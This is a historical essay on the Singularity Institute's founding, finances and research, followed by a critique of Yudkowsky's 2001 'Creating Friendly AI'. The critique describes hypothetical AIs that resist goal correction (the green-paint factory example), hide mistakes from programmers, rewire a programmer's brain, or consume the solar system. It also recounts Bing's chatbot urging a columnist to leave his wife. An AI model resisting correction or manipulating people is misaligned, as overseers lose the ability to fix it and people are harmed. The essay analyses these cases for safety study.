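The Singularity Institute was four years old and had two full-time employees when its staff prepared the *I, Robot* campaign in the summer of 2004. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins, had incorporated it on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology begun by Issa Rice. Yudkowsky was twenty and had met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropians' mailing list. They founded the institute to build a seed AI, a program that understands and rewrites its own code so that a more intelligent one can grow from it. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of Wikipedia's article on the institute, both men believed that someone could build a seed AI within a few decades, given enough money and effort.

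Before the Singularity Institute existed, Yudkowsky outlined it in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000. The institute would administer a long technical programme, beginning with a new programming language called Flare and leading, among other things, to a compiler that could optimise itself. By September he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete, partly because the institute now existed and partly because he had changed his mind about how to build an AI, but he kept the idea of Flare.

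### The purpose on the tax forms

American charities file a yearly return called Form 990, on which they state their main purpose. Timelines has collected the institute's wording, which changed three times by 2013:

- From 2000 to 2006, the purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose own goals lead it to benefit people and not harm them.
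- From 2007 to 2009, it was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence, to support new research, and to foster a community of researchers working on general AI and on safe and Friendly AI.
- From 2010 to 2012, it was to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, to foster a research community for safe general AI, and otherwise to improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology.
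- From 2013, it was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". The institute would do research, raise awareness, advise people and, "as necessary", build such an intelligence itself, with humane and stable goals.

The institute originally intended to create the Singularity itself. When it became tax-exempt in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first seed AI. Three years later its website still described a charity "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", a line quoted in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004). Later accounts tend to soften this aim. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave the institute several million dollars after 2015, says the founding mission was to "help humanity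 prepare".

In 2007 the institute still intended to build the machine, but it also wanted other people to work on the problem. The 2010 version no longer promised to build the machine, only to develop a theory of it. It also added the word "safe" to the clause about the research community, which had previously mentioned only general AI. A new clause about surviving future technology was broad enough to cover engineered diseases or nanotechnology. By then Yudkowsky had come to think that a superintelligence would be dangerous unless someone designed it very carefully. The 2013 version dropped the survival clause and the word "self-improving". It made the founders' entire original purpose the fourth item on a list and attached a condition to it.

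These statements often lagged behind what the staff were doing. In 2004 the institute told its supporters that it wouldn't start building until it had a finished theory of Friendliness, but it kept writing "create" on the form for two more years. It added "raise awareness" in 2013, after running a public conference for seven years and just as it decided to do less outreach. The direction of the changes is clear enough, but the wording for a given year isn't a reliable record of how people spent that year.

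### The first donors

At first the money came mostly from the Atkinses. They paid Yudkowsky a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on property they owned. The institute was based in Atlanta, and from April 2001 it could take tax-deductible donations by cheque or PayPal.

This arrangement lasted until November 2002, when Brian Atkins announced that the couple could no longer give money because of personal financial troubles. He stressed that they had not changed their minds about the institute, and both stayed on its board. Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, where he estimated that he would now need about $32,000 a year to live as before, because he was also losing his free housing. Another donor had given enough for four months. If he found no one to support him after that, he would use up his savings and then take a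 job that left him some energy for the work, which he said he would regard as a failure.

He didn't expect much from large foundations. He wrote that their fields of interest were too narrow, their funding cycles took many months, and their committees consisted of people "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He thought his best hope was a rich individual, or a small foundation whose founder could decide quickly. He was right, though it took three years for such a donor to appear.

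The letter also says that the institute had made a rule to pay Yudkowsky's fellowship only out of donations given specifically for that purpose, because he was both a director and the main recipient of its money. The rule protected donors who wanted to support something else, though the institute had little else to support in 2002.

The 2005 Wikipedia article calls 2002 the institute's best year so far and says that funding had doubled every year. Both accounts may be true, since funding can easily double from a very small start, and a charity with one large donor can have its best year just before losing that donor.

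### Flare and the missing programmers

The institute launched its first engineering project, Flare, in July 2001 with Dmitriy Myshkin as leader. Five people were eventually listed on the team, including Yudkowsky as architect. The Singularity Institute (2001) described Flare as the first "annotative" programming language. LISP, a language long popular with AI researchers, represents both programs and the data they work on as lists. Flare would represent both as XML, a format that labels each piece of a document. Because new labels can be added to XML without breaking what is already there, a programmer or another program could add notes to Flare code and leave the code itself intact.

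This mattered for a seed AI because such a machine has to read and change its own source code. The institute said it didn't believe that thinking depended on the choice of programming language. But it argued that existing tools were inadequate, and that Flare would let an AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code" without requiring the staff to become experts in writing compilers. It hoped to have the first line of code by late August 2001. It expected to begin work on the AI before Flare was ready, in which case the programmers would imitate Flare in Python and switch later.

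According to the Wikipedia article, the institute quietly shelved its programming language, Flare, within a year, having concluded that inventing a language to solve the problem of AI "just reflected an ignorance" of the underlying theory. Timelines dates the official cancellation to 2003. The Wikipedia article adds that the institute then tentatively planned to write its AI in C++ or Java, two ordinary commercial languages. The conclusion was sensible, because a better language would have helped only if someone had known what to write in it.

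In April 2002 Yudkowsky released a draft paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He introduced it as the institute's "shot at the problem" of finding a general theory of intelligence, which science had so far failed to solve. The paper treated intelligence as a large system of specialised parts that depend on one another, he explained in *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*. By April 2003 he was looking for people who could turn such ideas into a program. He told the institute's supporters that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract them. Much of his later blogging came out of this recruitment problem.

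The search became official a year later, when Emerson (2004) announced in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first newsletter, a coming software project to build the world's first artificial general intelligence. Emerson wrote that the design was close to completion but the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work, and that the institute would not begin a project that could threaten humanity until it had been "proven" that the result would be good for everyone. The development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. In June the institute named Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, as its second researcher and published a description of the kind of programmer it wanted.

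In the newsletter, the institute also explained why a small charity would attempt this. It argued that AI was easier to start on than devices connecting brains to computers, needed less money, and would probably arrive first. The institute would therefore hasten the Singularity by hastening AI, and protect it by making the AI Friendly. These aims conflict if proving an AI safe takes longer than building it. The institute's policy was to complete the proof first, which left the programmers it was recruiting with little to program. The project did not begin in the years that followed, and by 2010 the institute was promising a theory on its tax form.

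### Emerson, California and Peter Thiel

Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. He had helped organise a conference on accelerating technological change, and his skills were in fundraising and management. His newsletter shows how small the organisation was. It thanked nine volunteers by name, invited others to a chat room on Sunday evenings, and listed every donation for March and April. The donations came to about $9,200, assuming the five monthly donors paid in both months, and $7,000 of that came from one supporter, Edwin Evans. Three of the monthly donors gave $10 each.

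Emerson set out to raise $10,000 in matching pledges to fund what he called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The drive that followed raised $35,000 from July to October. He also recruited advisers whose names would reassure donors, beginning in October with Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute and Nick Bostrom. Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on ageing, joined soon after.

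In February 2005 the institute left Atlanta for Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters already lived. Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara. Michael Anissimov, who had been working part-time on publicity, followed in August and began working full-time.

The move soon helped the institute raise money. From December 2005 to February 2006, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to a total of $100,000. The drive reached its limit, so the institute gained about $200,000 in two months. Thiel joined its board of advisers before the drive ended. When a blogger suggested that Emerson had brought Thiel in, Emerson wrote to say that Thiel had been impressed by the institute's objectives and "especially by Yudkowsky's work". His correction appears in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*.

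Thiel's money changed how the institute worked. The best account of its finances is Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI* (2011), a study of its tax filings from 2002 to 2009. Reinhart read LessWrong, the institute's discussion site, but had no connection with the institute and had never donated to it, although the filings persuaded him to start. He found that the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005. In 2006 it began paying its officers regular salaries, and the total it paid them rose sharply that year.

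Reinhart found that the charity relied on a few rich people rather than the many small gifts from enthusiasts he had expected. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Together these gifts came to $323,000, most of that year's donations. Yudkowsky had wished for such donors in 2002, but relying on them left the institute exposed to the same misfortune, since a change in one person's finances or opinions could remove a large part of its budget.

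### OpenCog, a new president and a theft

With money available, the institute tried again to support building an AI. In 2007 it appointed Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had written about the Extropians, as director of research. In 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source project for creating general AI. Goertzel's company, Novamente, donated a large body of code written since 2001 to the project. A Google programme for student programmers paid for eleven interns that summer. Goertzel worked for the institute only on OpenCog and related projects.

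This was an odd project for an organisation that had promised in 2004 to prove such work safe before beginning it. The theory of Friendliness was still unfinished, and OpenCog's code was available to anyone. OpenCog was nowhere near dangerous, but that also meant it was far from achieving the purpose stated on the institute's tax form. The 2007 wording, with its support for a community working on general AI, fits Goertzel's approach better than Yudkowsky's. After Emerson left in early 2009, the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. That October he published an essay rejecting the institute's central argument.

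Michael Vassar introduced himself as president in February 2009. That year the institute started a visiting fellows programme, which brought in students to write papers and talks. Yudkowsky also finished the long series of posts on rationality that he had hoped would attract clever people. Many of the fellows had discovered the institute through LessWrong.

In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, uncovered an embezzlement at the institute. The institute reported a loss of $118,803 on its 2009 tax return and blamed a contractor, although it later referred to two former employees. It hired Labenz as chief compliance officer in December and made her chief operating officer the following April. By July 2012 it had won judgments requiring both people to repay everything, but it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

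The loss was large for the institute, which later filings imply had about $170,000 left at the end of 2009. The thieves had taken the equivalent of 70 per cent of that. The loss was also more than Yudkowsky's pay that year, which was reported as about $95,000. He told Reinhart that this included a thirteenth month because of a payroll company's mistake. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director two years later, wrote that nobody noticed the theft sooner because the institute had monitored its funds too little.

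### Muehlhauser's reforms and the new name

Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was running the institute by November. He explained in his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that Vassar kept the title of president but, at Vassar's own suggestion, no longer took a salary. In 2012 Vassar left to found a medical advice company. Muehlhauser admitted that his promotion had hurt the research team because it lost him as a researcher, so the team can't have been large.

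Muehlhauser began with practices that most charities take for granted. The institute published a strategic plan, progress reports and, from July 2012, a monthly newsletter. It moved its rationality training to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, published a long review explaining why he would not recommend the institute to donors. Muehlhauser replied partly by listing problems the institute was already fixing. In November the institute held the first of a series of week-long workshops on mathematical logic and probability.

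Timelines credits him with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation among donors, but its sources are Muehlhauser himself, his successor and a commenter on LessWrong. The tax filings provide some evidence that is more independent. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in the news organisation's charity database, gives figures from 2010 onwards, which the table shows in thousands of dollars.

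| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 915 | 946 | 1,634 | 1,722 |
| Donations | 756 | 664 | 1,006 | 1,329 |
| Programme fees, mainly the Summit | 159 | 282 | 295 | 1 |
| Sales of assets | 0 | 0 | 332 | 366 |
| Total spending | 645 | 956 | 1,314 | 702 |
| Officers' pay and other salaries | 201 | 321 | 428 | 301 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 440 | 430 | 752 | 1,778 |

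Donations doubled between 2011 and 2013. Muehlhauser may deserve much of the credit, but new donors had begun to appear before he took over. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, joined Evans in matching up to $125,000 of other people's gifts. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn, Evans and Thiel's foundation among donors of at least $500,000. Evans, whose $7,000 made up three-quarters of the donations over two months in 2004, later chaired the board.

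Only scattered figures are available for earlier years. Reinhart reports that the institute held about $32,000 at the end of 2004 and that its income exceeded its spending in every year he studied except 2008. Staff numbers are also incomplete, but there were two full-time employees in the spring of 2004 and at least three by August 2005. In 2010 the institute paid its officers $201,000 and paid no other salaries, although it also used contractors. Even in 2012, the most expensive year in the table, the $428,000 it spent on pay can't have supported more than a small staff.

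In December 2012 Singularity University, a training organisation in Silicon Valley, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the institute's yearly conference. On 30 January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Singularity University took over its old web address. ProPublica lists about $698,000 from asset sales by the institute across 2012 and 2013, more than the institute had spent in 2010. ProPublica does not identify the assets, but the institute had reported no such sales in the previous two years, and the timing suggests that most of the money came from the Summit and the name.

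The sale also removed a regular source of income. Programme fees fell from $295,000 to about $1,000, while spending fell by almost half, partly because the institute no longer had to pay for a large conference. It finished 2013 with enough in reserve for two and a half years at that year's rate of spending. Reinhart had warned in 2011 that the institute could not last one year without new donations.

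Muehlhauser (2013), in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, called the change a "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute. About fifty people celebrated it at a party in San Francisco in April. They included Yudkowsky and eleven visiting researchers, who were midway through the second workshop.

### Research and outreach

The new name implied that the institute had not been primarily a research organisation before, and its record supports this. Its main products in the first five years were long documents by Yudkowsky, which he soon replaced. By May 2004 the institute was describing *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length work of 2001, in its newsletter as an "informal precursor" to a formal theory. He began his next major proposal, also from May 2004, with a note that it "should not become dreadfully obsolete until late June". The formal theory had not appeared by late 2005, and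 *Levels of Organization* was still the most detailed account the institute had made public.

The institute's output rose after 2008, when Yudkowsky's two chapters came out in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection that Bostrom co-edited. Reinhart lists ten papers and talks from 2009 by fellows and staff. Three were by Carl Shulman, alone or with a colleague. Several were on subjects few others were studying, such as arms control before an intelligence explosion. But four were talks at the institute's own Summit, and none of the ten described a working system or an experiment.

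Outreach produced more results that outsiders could measure. The institute held a Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. Admission was free at first, but by 2010 the conference was making a profit. According to the institute's 2011 strategic plan, LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in over two dozen cities. Timelines reports that the Summit helped interest the physicist Max Tegmark in the subject, and that he later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with risks from AI. When the institute asked its larger 2013 donors how they had first heard of it, four named Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

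Judging by what it produced, it is roughly fair to describe the institute from 2006 to 2012 as a publicity organisation that called itself a research institute. But its outreach also brought in researchers and the money to pay them, as Yudkowsky had planned in 2003. Nate Soares, then a programmer at Google, came to a workshop in December 2013 and was running the institute eighteen months later. It is also hard to say how much theory to expect from one or two researchers on a budget that was below a million dollars a year until 2012.

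The institute's promises are harder to defend than its budget. In 2004 it told donors that its design for a general AI was nearly complete and asked them to fund the remaining theory. Donors had no way to check this. Seven years later, Reinhart could see from the filings that the Summit paid for itself, but he found no evidence in them of whether the research was any good, and he asked how donors could verify its value in the future.

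## The 2001 case for Friendly AI

The institute was less than a year old when it published its first large piece of research, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), on 15 June 2001. In more than two hundred pages, Yudkowsky, then twenty-one, tried to explain how to build a machine that would stay benevolent however intelligent it became. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), had appeared on Ray Kurzweil's website six weeks earlier.

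Yudkowsky described a Friendly AI as one that does what people ask as long as this hurts nobody else, and that doesn't cause unwanted pain, death or changes. He expected arguments about the details, but thought that if 95 per cent of humanity would object to an AI wiping everyone out, programmers had at least one definite target. Most of the book is about how to meet it. A summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes the subject as the design of goal systems, rather than the design of intelligence or the choice of particular goals.

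Yudkowsky planned for a hard takeoff, an intelligence explosion that carries a machine from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours. He thought this was the most likely outcome and also the right one to prepare for. He wrote that a cautious forecast of a toll bridge's income assumes half the expected traffic, but the engineer designing it should assume ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. By the same reasoning, he assumed that the AI would have its own nanotechnology, that nobody would be able to pull the plug, and that its programmers would make basic philosophical mistakes. He argued that safeguards that relied on the machine being weak, stupid or misinformed would eventually fail, so the machine had to want to be Friendly.

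### Traits that evolution built

A person who gets punched in the nose usually wants to punch back, but Yudkowsky concluded that a newly built AI might only decide not to stand in the same place next time. A slightly more experienced AI, knowing that people act for reasons, might ask whether the punch had been necessary and whether it should sometimes punch itself. To decide to hit back, the AI would have to work out that the attacker meant to harm it, that the two of them were something like opponents in a game of chess, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Few people ever reason this through, because they have an instinct to retaliate that includes a rush of adrenaline and a rough sense of how much force is acceptable.

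He called such an instinct a complex functional adaptation, meaning a trait with many parts that work together, assembled by natural selection over a very long time. Nothing comparable happens when a programmer writes code. He argued that an instinct for revenge was no more likely to appear in a program by itself than a pizza was to grow on a palm tree.

He applied the argument to selfishness as well. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so human drives centre on the individual, but an AI's designer need not centre its goals on the AI itself. He said such a machine would differ from a saint who has given up personal interests, because it would never have had any. He considered this the greatest difference between a human being and a Friendly AI, and thought science fiction had missed it.

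Self-serving beliefs have a similar origin. Yudkowsky imagined four equally able people who want to lead a tribe of hunter-gatherers. One admits to wanting the perks and gets no support. One modestly promises to do as well as anybody else. One lies about being the best, but the rest of the tribe are good at spotting liars and see through it. The fourth sincerely overrates himself, so he can make the grandest promises without lying, and he wins. Where people are good at spotting lies, an honest mistake in one's own favour is an advantage. A machine without this evolutionary history has no more reason to bias its beliefs towards itself than towards "an arbitrarily selected tadpole in some puddle".

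Yudkowsky often heard the objection that an AI would find revenge or ambition useful and so would give itself the instinct. He answered that if retaliating really served the AI's supergoal (the goal it wants for its own sake, from which its other goals derive), the AI could retaliate without any instinct. People need instincts because their neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, which leaves no time to reason in a fight. A processor running at two billion steps a second could repeat the reasoning each time. He estimated that a built-in reflex would increase speed by between 0.01 and 1 per cent, but it would also make the AI retaliate when doing so did harm. An AI that cared about the harm would not give itself the reflex.

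Others suggested that programmers might have to evolve their AIs instead of designing them, and that this would bring back human traits. Yudkowsky replied that selecting programs by their test scores is nothing like life in a tribe. To get self-serving beliefs, the programmers would have to set up competition and cooperation, opportunities to lie, and some equivalent of a face that gives liars away.

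The argument is persuasive about motives, but it doesn't show that a machine without human motives is safe, and Yudkowsky knew this. He pointed out that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final one. Whatever an AI's goal is, the AI will usually achieve more of it if something with the same goal continues to exist and becomes more capable. Turning all the matter in the solar system into computers, including human bodies, would serve many goals, and a machine indifferent to people would have no reason to spare them. He gave this as the main reason the first superintelligence had to be Friendly, but he didn't think it was a serious obstacle to building a Friendly AI. He argued that in a Friendly AI, an intermediate goal gets all its value from the supergoal and so cannot override it. The whole case for safety therefore depends on getting the supergoal right.

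### What the films got wrong

Yudkowsky called the idea of a machine slave revolt, as in *R.U.R.* and its successors, "outright silly", because he thought resentment had to evolve and could not simply arise in a machine that people design. He argued that our ancestors lived for millions of years in groups where politics helped decide who got food and mates, so they evolved to notice exploitation, resent it and wait for a chance to replace the chief. In his view, an AI might act in ways people would regard as hostile, and might even kill everyone, but it would not brood beforehand or make a speech comparing humanity to the dinosaurs, as a machine does in *The Matrix*. He enjoyed that film and *Terminator 2*. He named Skynet as a typical evil Hollywood AI in one place, but elsewhere he said the machines of the *Terminator* films had too little personality to qualify.

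Yudkowsky thought these films did practical harm because they had "trained us to worry about exactly the wrong things". A viewer who expects an AI to rebel like a slave will propose restraints, such as unbreakable laws, forbidden thoughts, and further safeguards to protect the first ones. He called this the adversarial attitude. He argued that such restraints would not hold a self-improving AI that had stopped wanting to be Friendly, and would only get in the way of one that did want to be. *What is Friendly AI?* compares people who propose them to people who charge at a door they believe is locked and find it ajar. It also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a machine will have human good sense and walking away after typing in its goals.

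Nearly fifty pages into his book Yudkowsky put a list of film clichés about AI. Among them were these:

- Every AI, however primitive, understands ordinary language. Even one that disastrously misinterprets its mission never needs help with spoken English.
- AIs know nothing about tears or laughter, always ask about them and never understand the explanation. They never have to ask about subtler feelings, such as the wish to win someone over in conversation, because they already have them.
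- All AIs behave like emotionally repressed people. An evil one that turns good acquires human emotions gradually, but a good one that turns evil gets all the nasty ones at once.
- AIs think at exactly human speed, except when someone gives them a stereotypically intellectual task, which they finish instantly.
- They report the results of their arithmetic to a few more decimal places than anyone needs.

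He conceded that two science fiction clichés were fairly realistic. He thought a ship's computer would beat the whole crew at chess, and that a newborn AI could take over the world's computer network in five minutes because people are so bad at network security.

The first item on the list has held up poorly. Since ChatGPT came out in 2022, millions of people have used machines that are fluent in ordinary language but still make elementary mistakes. The second item has held up better, since the same machines can produce long explanations of why people cry.

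The way these systems learned language is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's case than the fact that they learned it. Their developers trained them to predict huge quantities of human writing, which is full of anger, flattery, jealousy and threats. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist for the *New York Times*, published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft presumably had not intended the chatbot to behave this way.

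This can be read as a refutation of Yudkowsky's argument that a machine would lack human patterns unless someone deliberately put them there. Engineers have put them there without trying, by training language models on human text. That text even includes the film speeches he made fun of, so a model can produce one with little prompting. On this reading, his argument was about source code and missed that human traits would arrive through training text. A designer in 2001 who took his advice and stopped worrying about spite or self-justification would have been unprepared for the chatbots of 2023.

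A defender of the thesis would reply that the machine copied these patterns from people, who got them from evolution. In a footnote, Yudkowsky had allowed that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature. He added that such an AI would understand the context so poorly that it might instead try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and complain of not being loved. This description roughly fits the Bing chatbot. A program that writes angry sentences also doesn't necessarily have anger among its goals, and developers can often train it to stop writing them.

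The defence succeeds, but it makes the thesis much less useful. In 2001, designers could use the argument to decide which dangers to ignore. Designers of a machine that has learned from human text have to check for human failings as well as inhuman ones, and they can't easily tell whether the machine is only imitating resentment or has something that would guide its actions as resentment would.

### Djinns and golems

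In many stories about dangerous machines, the machine feels no resentment. These stories descend from the tale in which someone makes a wish and gets exactly what they literally asked for. Yudkowsky divided these tales into two kinds. In the diabolic kind, the wish-granter has desires of its own and twists the words to suit them, as when a djinn hears a man wish for renewed youth and turns him into a baby. In the golemic kind, the servant bears no grudge but doesn't understand what its master meant. Yudkowsky borrowed his examples from the comic novelist Terry Pratchett, whose golems dig ditches ten miles long and polish dishes until they are as thin as paper.

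To explain the difference, he pictured all the possible interpretations of a wish as points in a space. Those that satisfy both the letter and the spirit of the wish form a compact cluster near the middle, and those that satisfy only the letter lie around the edges. A diabolic servant's own desires push it towards the edge, while a golemic one picks a point more or less at random because it can't see that the middle is any better.

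Yudkowsky dismissed most of the diabolic stories as fairy tales about human spite. He took the golemic problem seriously, but thought people were wrong to try to solve it by adding ever more clauses and exceptions to their wishes. When we decide to cross a street, we don't worry that we might take this to mean paving it over, because we formed the intention ourselves and know what it was for. He therefore wanted programmers to give the AI whatever in them produces their wishes, not just the wishes themselves. This example shows that a mind can understand its own intentions, but it is much less helpful in explaining how to get those intentions into another mind.

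His worst case of a golem was an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI converts the solar system into computers to work on the problem and kills everyone in the process. He recalled hearing this version from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

Yudkowsky saw two ways the catastrophe could happen. In the first, the AI has a good supergoal but doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that its plan violates it. He thought this unlikely. A simple check on how many grams of matter a plan would affect should be enough to trigger a closer look, and an AI clever enough to dismantle planets would be clever enough to notice the people on them. He also expected researchers to see a hundred harmless blunders before a fatal one. But he described how he could be wrong. An immature AI might make an innocent mistake that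 wrecks its goals without anyone noticing, and the consequences might appear only after it had become clever enough to hide them.

In the second, the programmers make the proof the AI's only supergoal. He wrote that this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", because it would remove everything that makes a proof worth having, including somebody to read it. But he admitted that milder versions of the same mistake were among the most common proposals he heard. People who wanted firm control of a machine would take something they valued as a means, make it the machine's final goal, and feel safer because it now sounded absolute.

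### Painting cars green

*What is Friendly AI?* illustrates the problem with an absolute goal using an AI in a car factory. Its programmers have given it the fixed supergoal of painting cars green, but the factory's managers then decide they want red cars. The AI predicts that if it lets anyone change its goal, it will paint fewer cars green. Its only standard is the number of green cars, so it resists. It will also resist if the programmers try to fix the underlying fault by making its goals open to revision, since this too might lead to fewer green cars. A young AI would not be very good at resisting, which is a reason to correct the fault early. The article compares the fault to the Y2K bug, which came from storing years as two digits and would have cost almost nothing to avoid but cost a great deal to fix.

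Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its goal as a belief that could be mistaken. Suppose a programmer tells an AI that the sky is blue, and says the next day that it is a different colour at night. A sensible AI accepts the correction, because it believed the sky was blue only on the programmer's word, and the programmer now knows better. Yudkowsky wanted goals to work the same way. The AI would aim at something outside itself, roughly what people really want from it, and would treat its current instructions as evidence about what that is. He called this external reference semantics.

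A calculation with purely illustrative numbers shows the difference. An AI has 1,000 cars to paint, and it starts out 90 per cent sure that people want them green and 10 per cent sure that they want them red. If people do want red, there is a 90 per cent chance that the manager will say so. If they want green, there is a 1 per cent chance that the manager will say "red" by mistake. The manager says "red". The probability that people really want red is then

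(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.090 ÷ 0.099, or about 91 per cent.

The table compares what each kind of AI expects from its two options.

| | Goes on painting green | Changes to red |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal: number of green cars | 1,000 | 0 |
| Uncertain goal: expected number of cars in the colour people want | 91 | 909 |

The second AI changes colour because doing so serves its goal. It also has a reason to let the manager speak. It can expect to get 981 cars right if it waits and does as the manager says, but only 900 if it ignores all instructions and paints every car green, so cutting the telephone line would work against its goal.

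Yudkowsky worked through a similar case in which an AI starts out 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. If a programmer then says once that it is unFriendly, the AI becomes 99.9 per cent sure that it is unFriendly. Programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions than about good ones, so if nobody comments, the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly rises from 90 to about 95 per cent.

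The car factory example shows one of the scheme's weaknesses. Suppose the AI had begun 99.99 per cent sure that people wanted green. After hearing "red", it would still be more than 99 per cent sure of green, and would conclude that the manager had misspoken. That is reasonable if the AI has good grounds for its confidence, but if the confidence came from an early programming error, the AI is almost as hard to correct as the one with the fixed goal.

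Yudkowsky warned that uncertain goals alone would not make an AI safe. Calling a number a probability doesn't make it one, he wrote, and a careless design would end up valuing whatever signal adjusts the number. He illustrated this with a series of dialogues in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The first AI starts turning the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer amends the design, and the next AI decides that its real purpose is to make him satisfied with its goals, so it offers to rewire his brain. The third understands the objection and agrees to revise its goals, but it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation, and only the fourth thinks to ask before acting.

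He added further layers to deal with such cases. The AI would consider why its programmers had given it a goal and discount any goal it had acquired by accident. It would practise moral decisions with parts of its mind switched off or with false information. All of this depended on the AI believing its programmers, including their claim to be reliable. He acknowledged that this was circular but thought it harmless as long as the claim was true. But if the AI caught them in a deliberate lie about something fundamental, it might have to throw out nearly everything it had learned from them. He therefore wanted the programmers never to lie to it, or even exaggerate how sure they were.

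The institute never built this system, so no experiment showed whether the layers would work together. But the basic insight, that a machine certain of its goal has a reason to prevent anyone from correcting it, doesn't depend on the layers. The machine has this reason even if its goal is as harmless as painting something green and it has no wish to survive for its own sake.

### Building it first

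Yudkowsky drew political conclusions from this in the last part of his book. He accepted Nick Bostrom's account of existential risks, which would kill off humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and noted that Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven ways humanity could suddenly go extinct. But he thought that people who aren't used to such dangers tend to run from one straight into another. They might reject a plan with a definite 20 per cent risk of extinction in favour of one with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of leaving a 90 per cent risk. The second plan sounds more hopeful, but its total risk of extinction is 85.5 per cent.

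He put Bill Joy's relinquishment proposal in this category. Joy had written that "we" must give up certain technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" existed. He argued that if humanity could agree not to build AI, it could more easily agree to end world hunger. At best, the United States and most other countries would ban AI, but computers would keep getting faster. AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". He wanted to see people abolish nuclear weapons as a trial run before he would believe that they could halt progress in computing.

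He was hardly more favourable to regulation. Every proposal he had heard for compulsory safety features involved something "unbreakable" or "absolute", and he expected Congress to choose a version of Asimov's Laws. Even a good theory would be hard to enforce. A law can require programmers to write well-organised code, but those who don't understand the idea will write code that only looks well organised, and no court could tell whether a team had been honest with its AI. A review board would help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. He preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would probably have the cleverest researchers, who would also be best able to understand Friendliness. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who wanted public regulation of AI, soon disagreed with him.

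This was a large assumption, because people who are good at building AI don't necessarily care about making it safe, and Yudkowsky gave little evidence that the two go together. He did see that competition could undermine the plan. If computing power became so plentiful that careless methods worked as well as careful ones, he thought humanity might survive a race among ten leading projects but not among a hundred.

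Yudkowsky recommended what the institute was already doing, which was to choose a preferred technology and speed up its development. He thought Friendly AI should come before advanced nanotechnology because AI is the only invention that people could give a conscience. A Friendly AI could help make nanotechnology safe and refuse to design weapons with it, while safe nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe. He also argued that delay was dangerous. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI, because brute force can replace understanding, but they don't make it easier to build a Friendly one. The longer work on Friendliness was delayed, the less skill someone else would need to build an AI that wasn't Friendly first.

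*What is Friendly AI?* states the institute's belief that true AI was possible within ten years, and acknowledges that this is not a cautious forecast. Yudkowsky also expected that making an AI Friendly would take fewer programmer-hours than building the rest of it, "by at least an order of magnitude". By that estimate, a responsible project would lose hardly any time to a reckless one.

The ten years ended in 2011 without a general AI from the institute or anyone else. The second estimate is harder to check because nobody has finished a Friendly AI and recorded how long the programming took. But the institute reported a discouraging sign in 2004, when it said the theory of Friendliness was further behind than the AI design. This doesn't quite contradict the estimate, which covered programming and not the work of understanding what to program, but a project that has to wait for that understanding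 still loses its lead.

Yudkowsky's estimate applied only if people designed their AI, a condition that now looks more important than the number. He wrote that with enough computing power, programmers might instead get an AI by a process like directed evolution, and that Friendliness could then take up most of their effort. Developers of the language models of the 2020s relied on enormous computing power and automatic training instead of designing the models piece by piece. Although this was not directed evolution, it was closer to that process than to the deliberate design his estimate assumed.

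### The reversal

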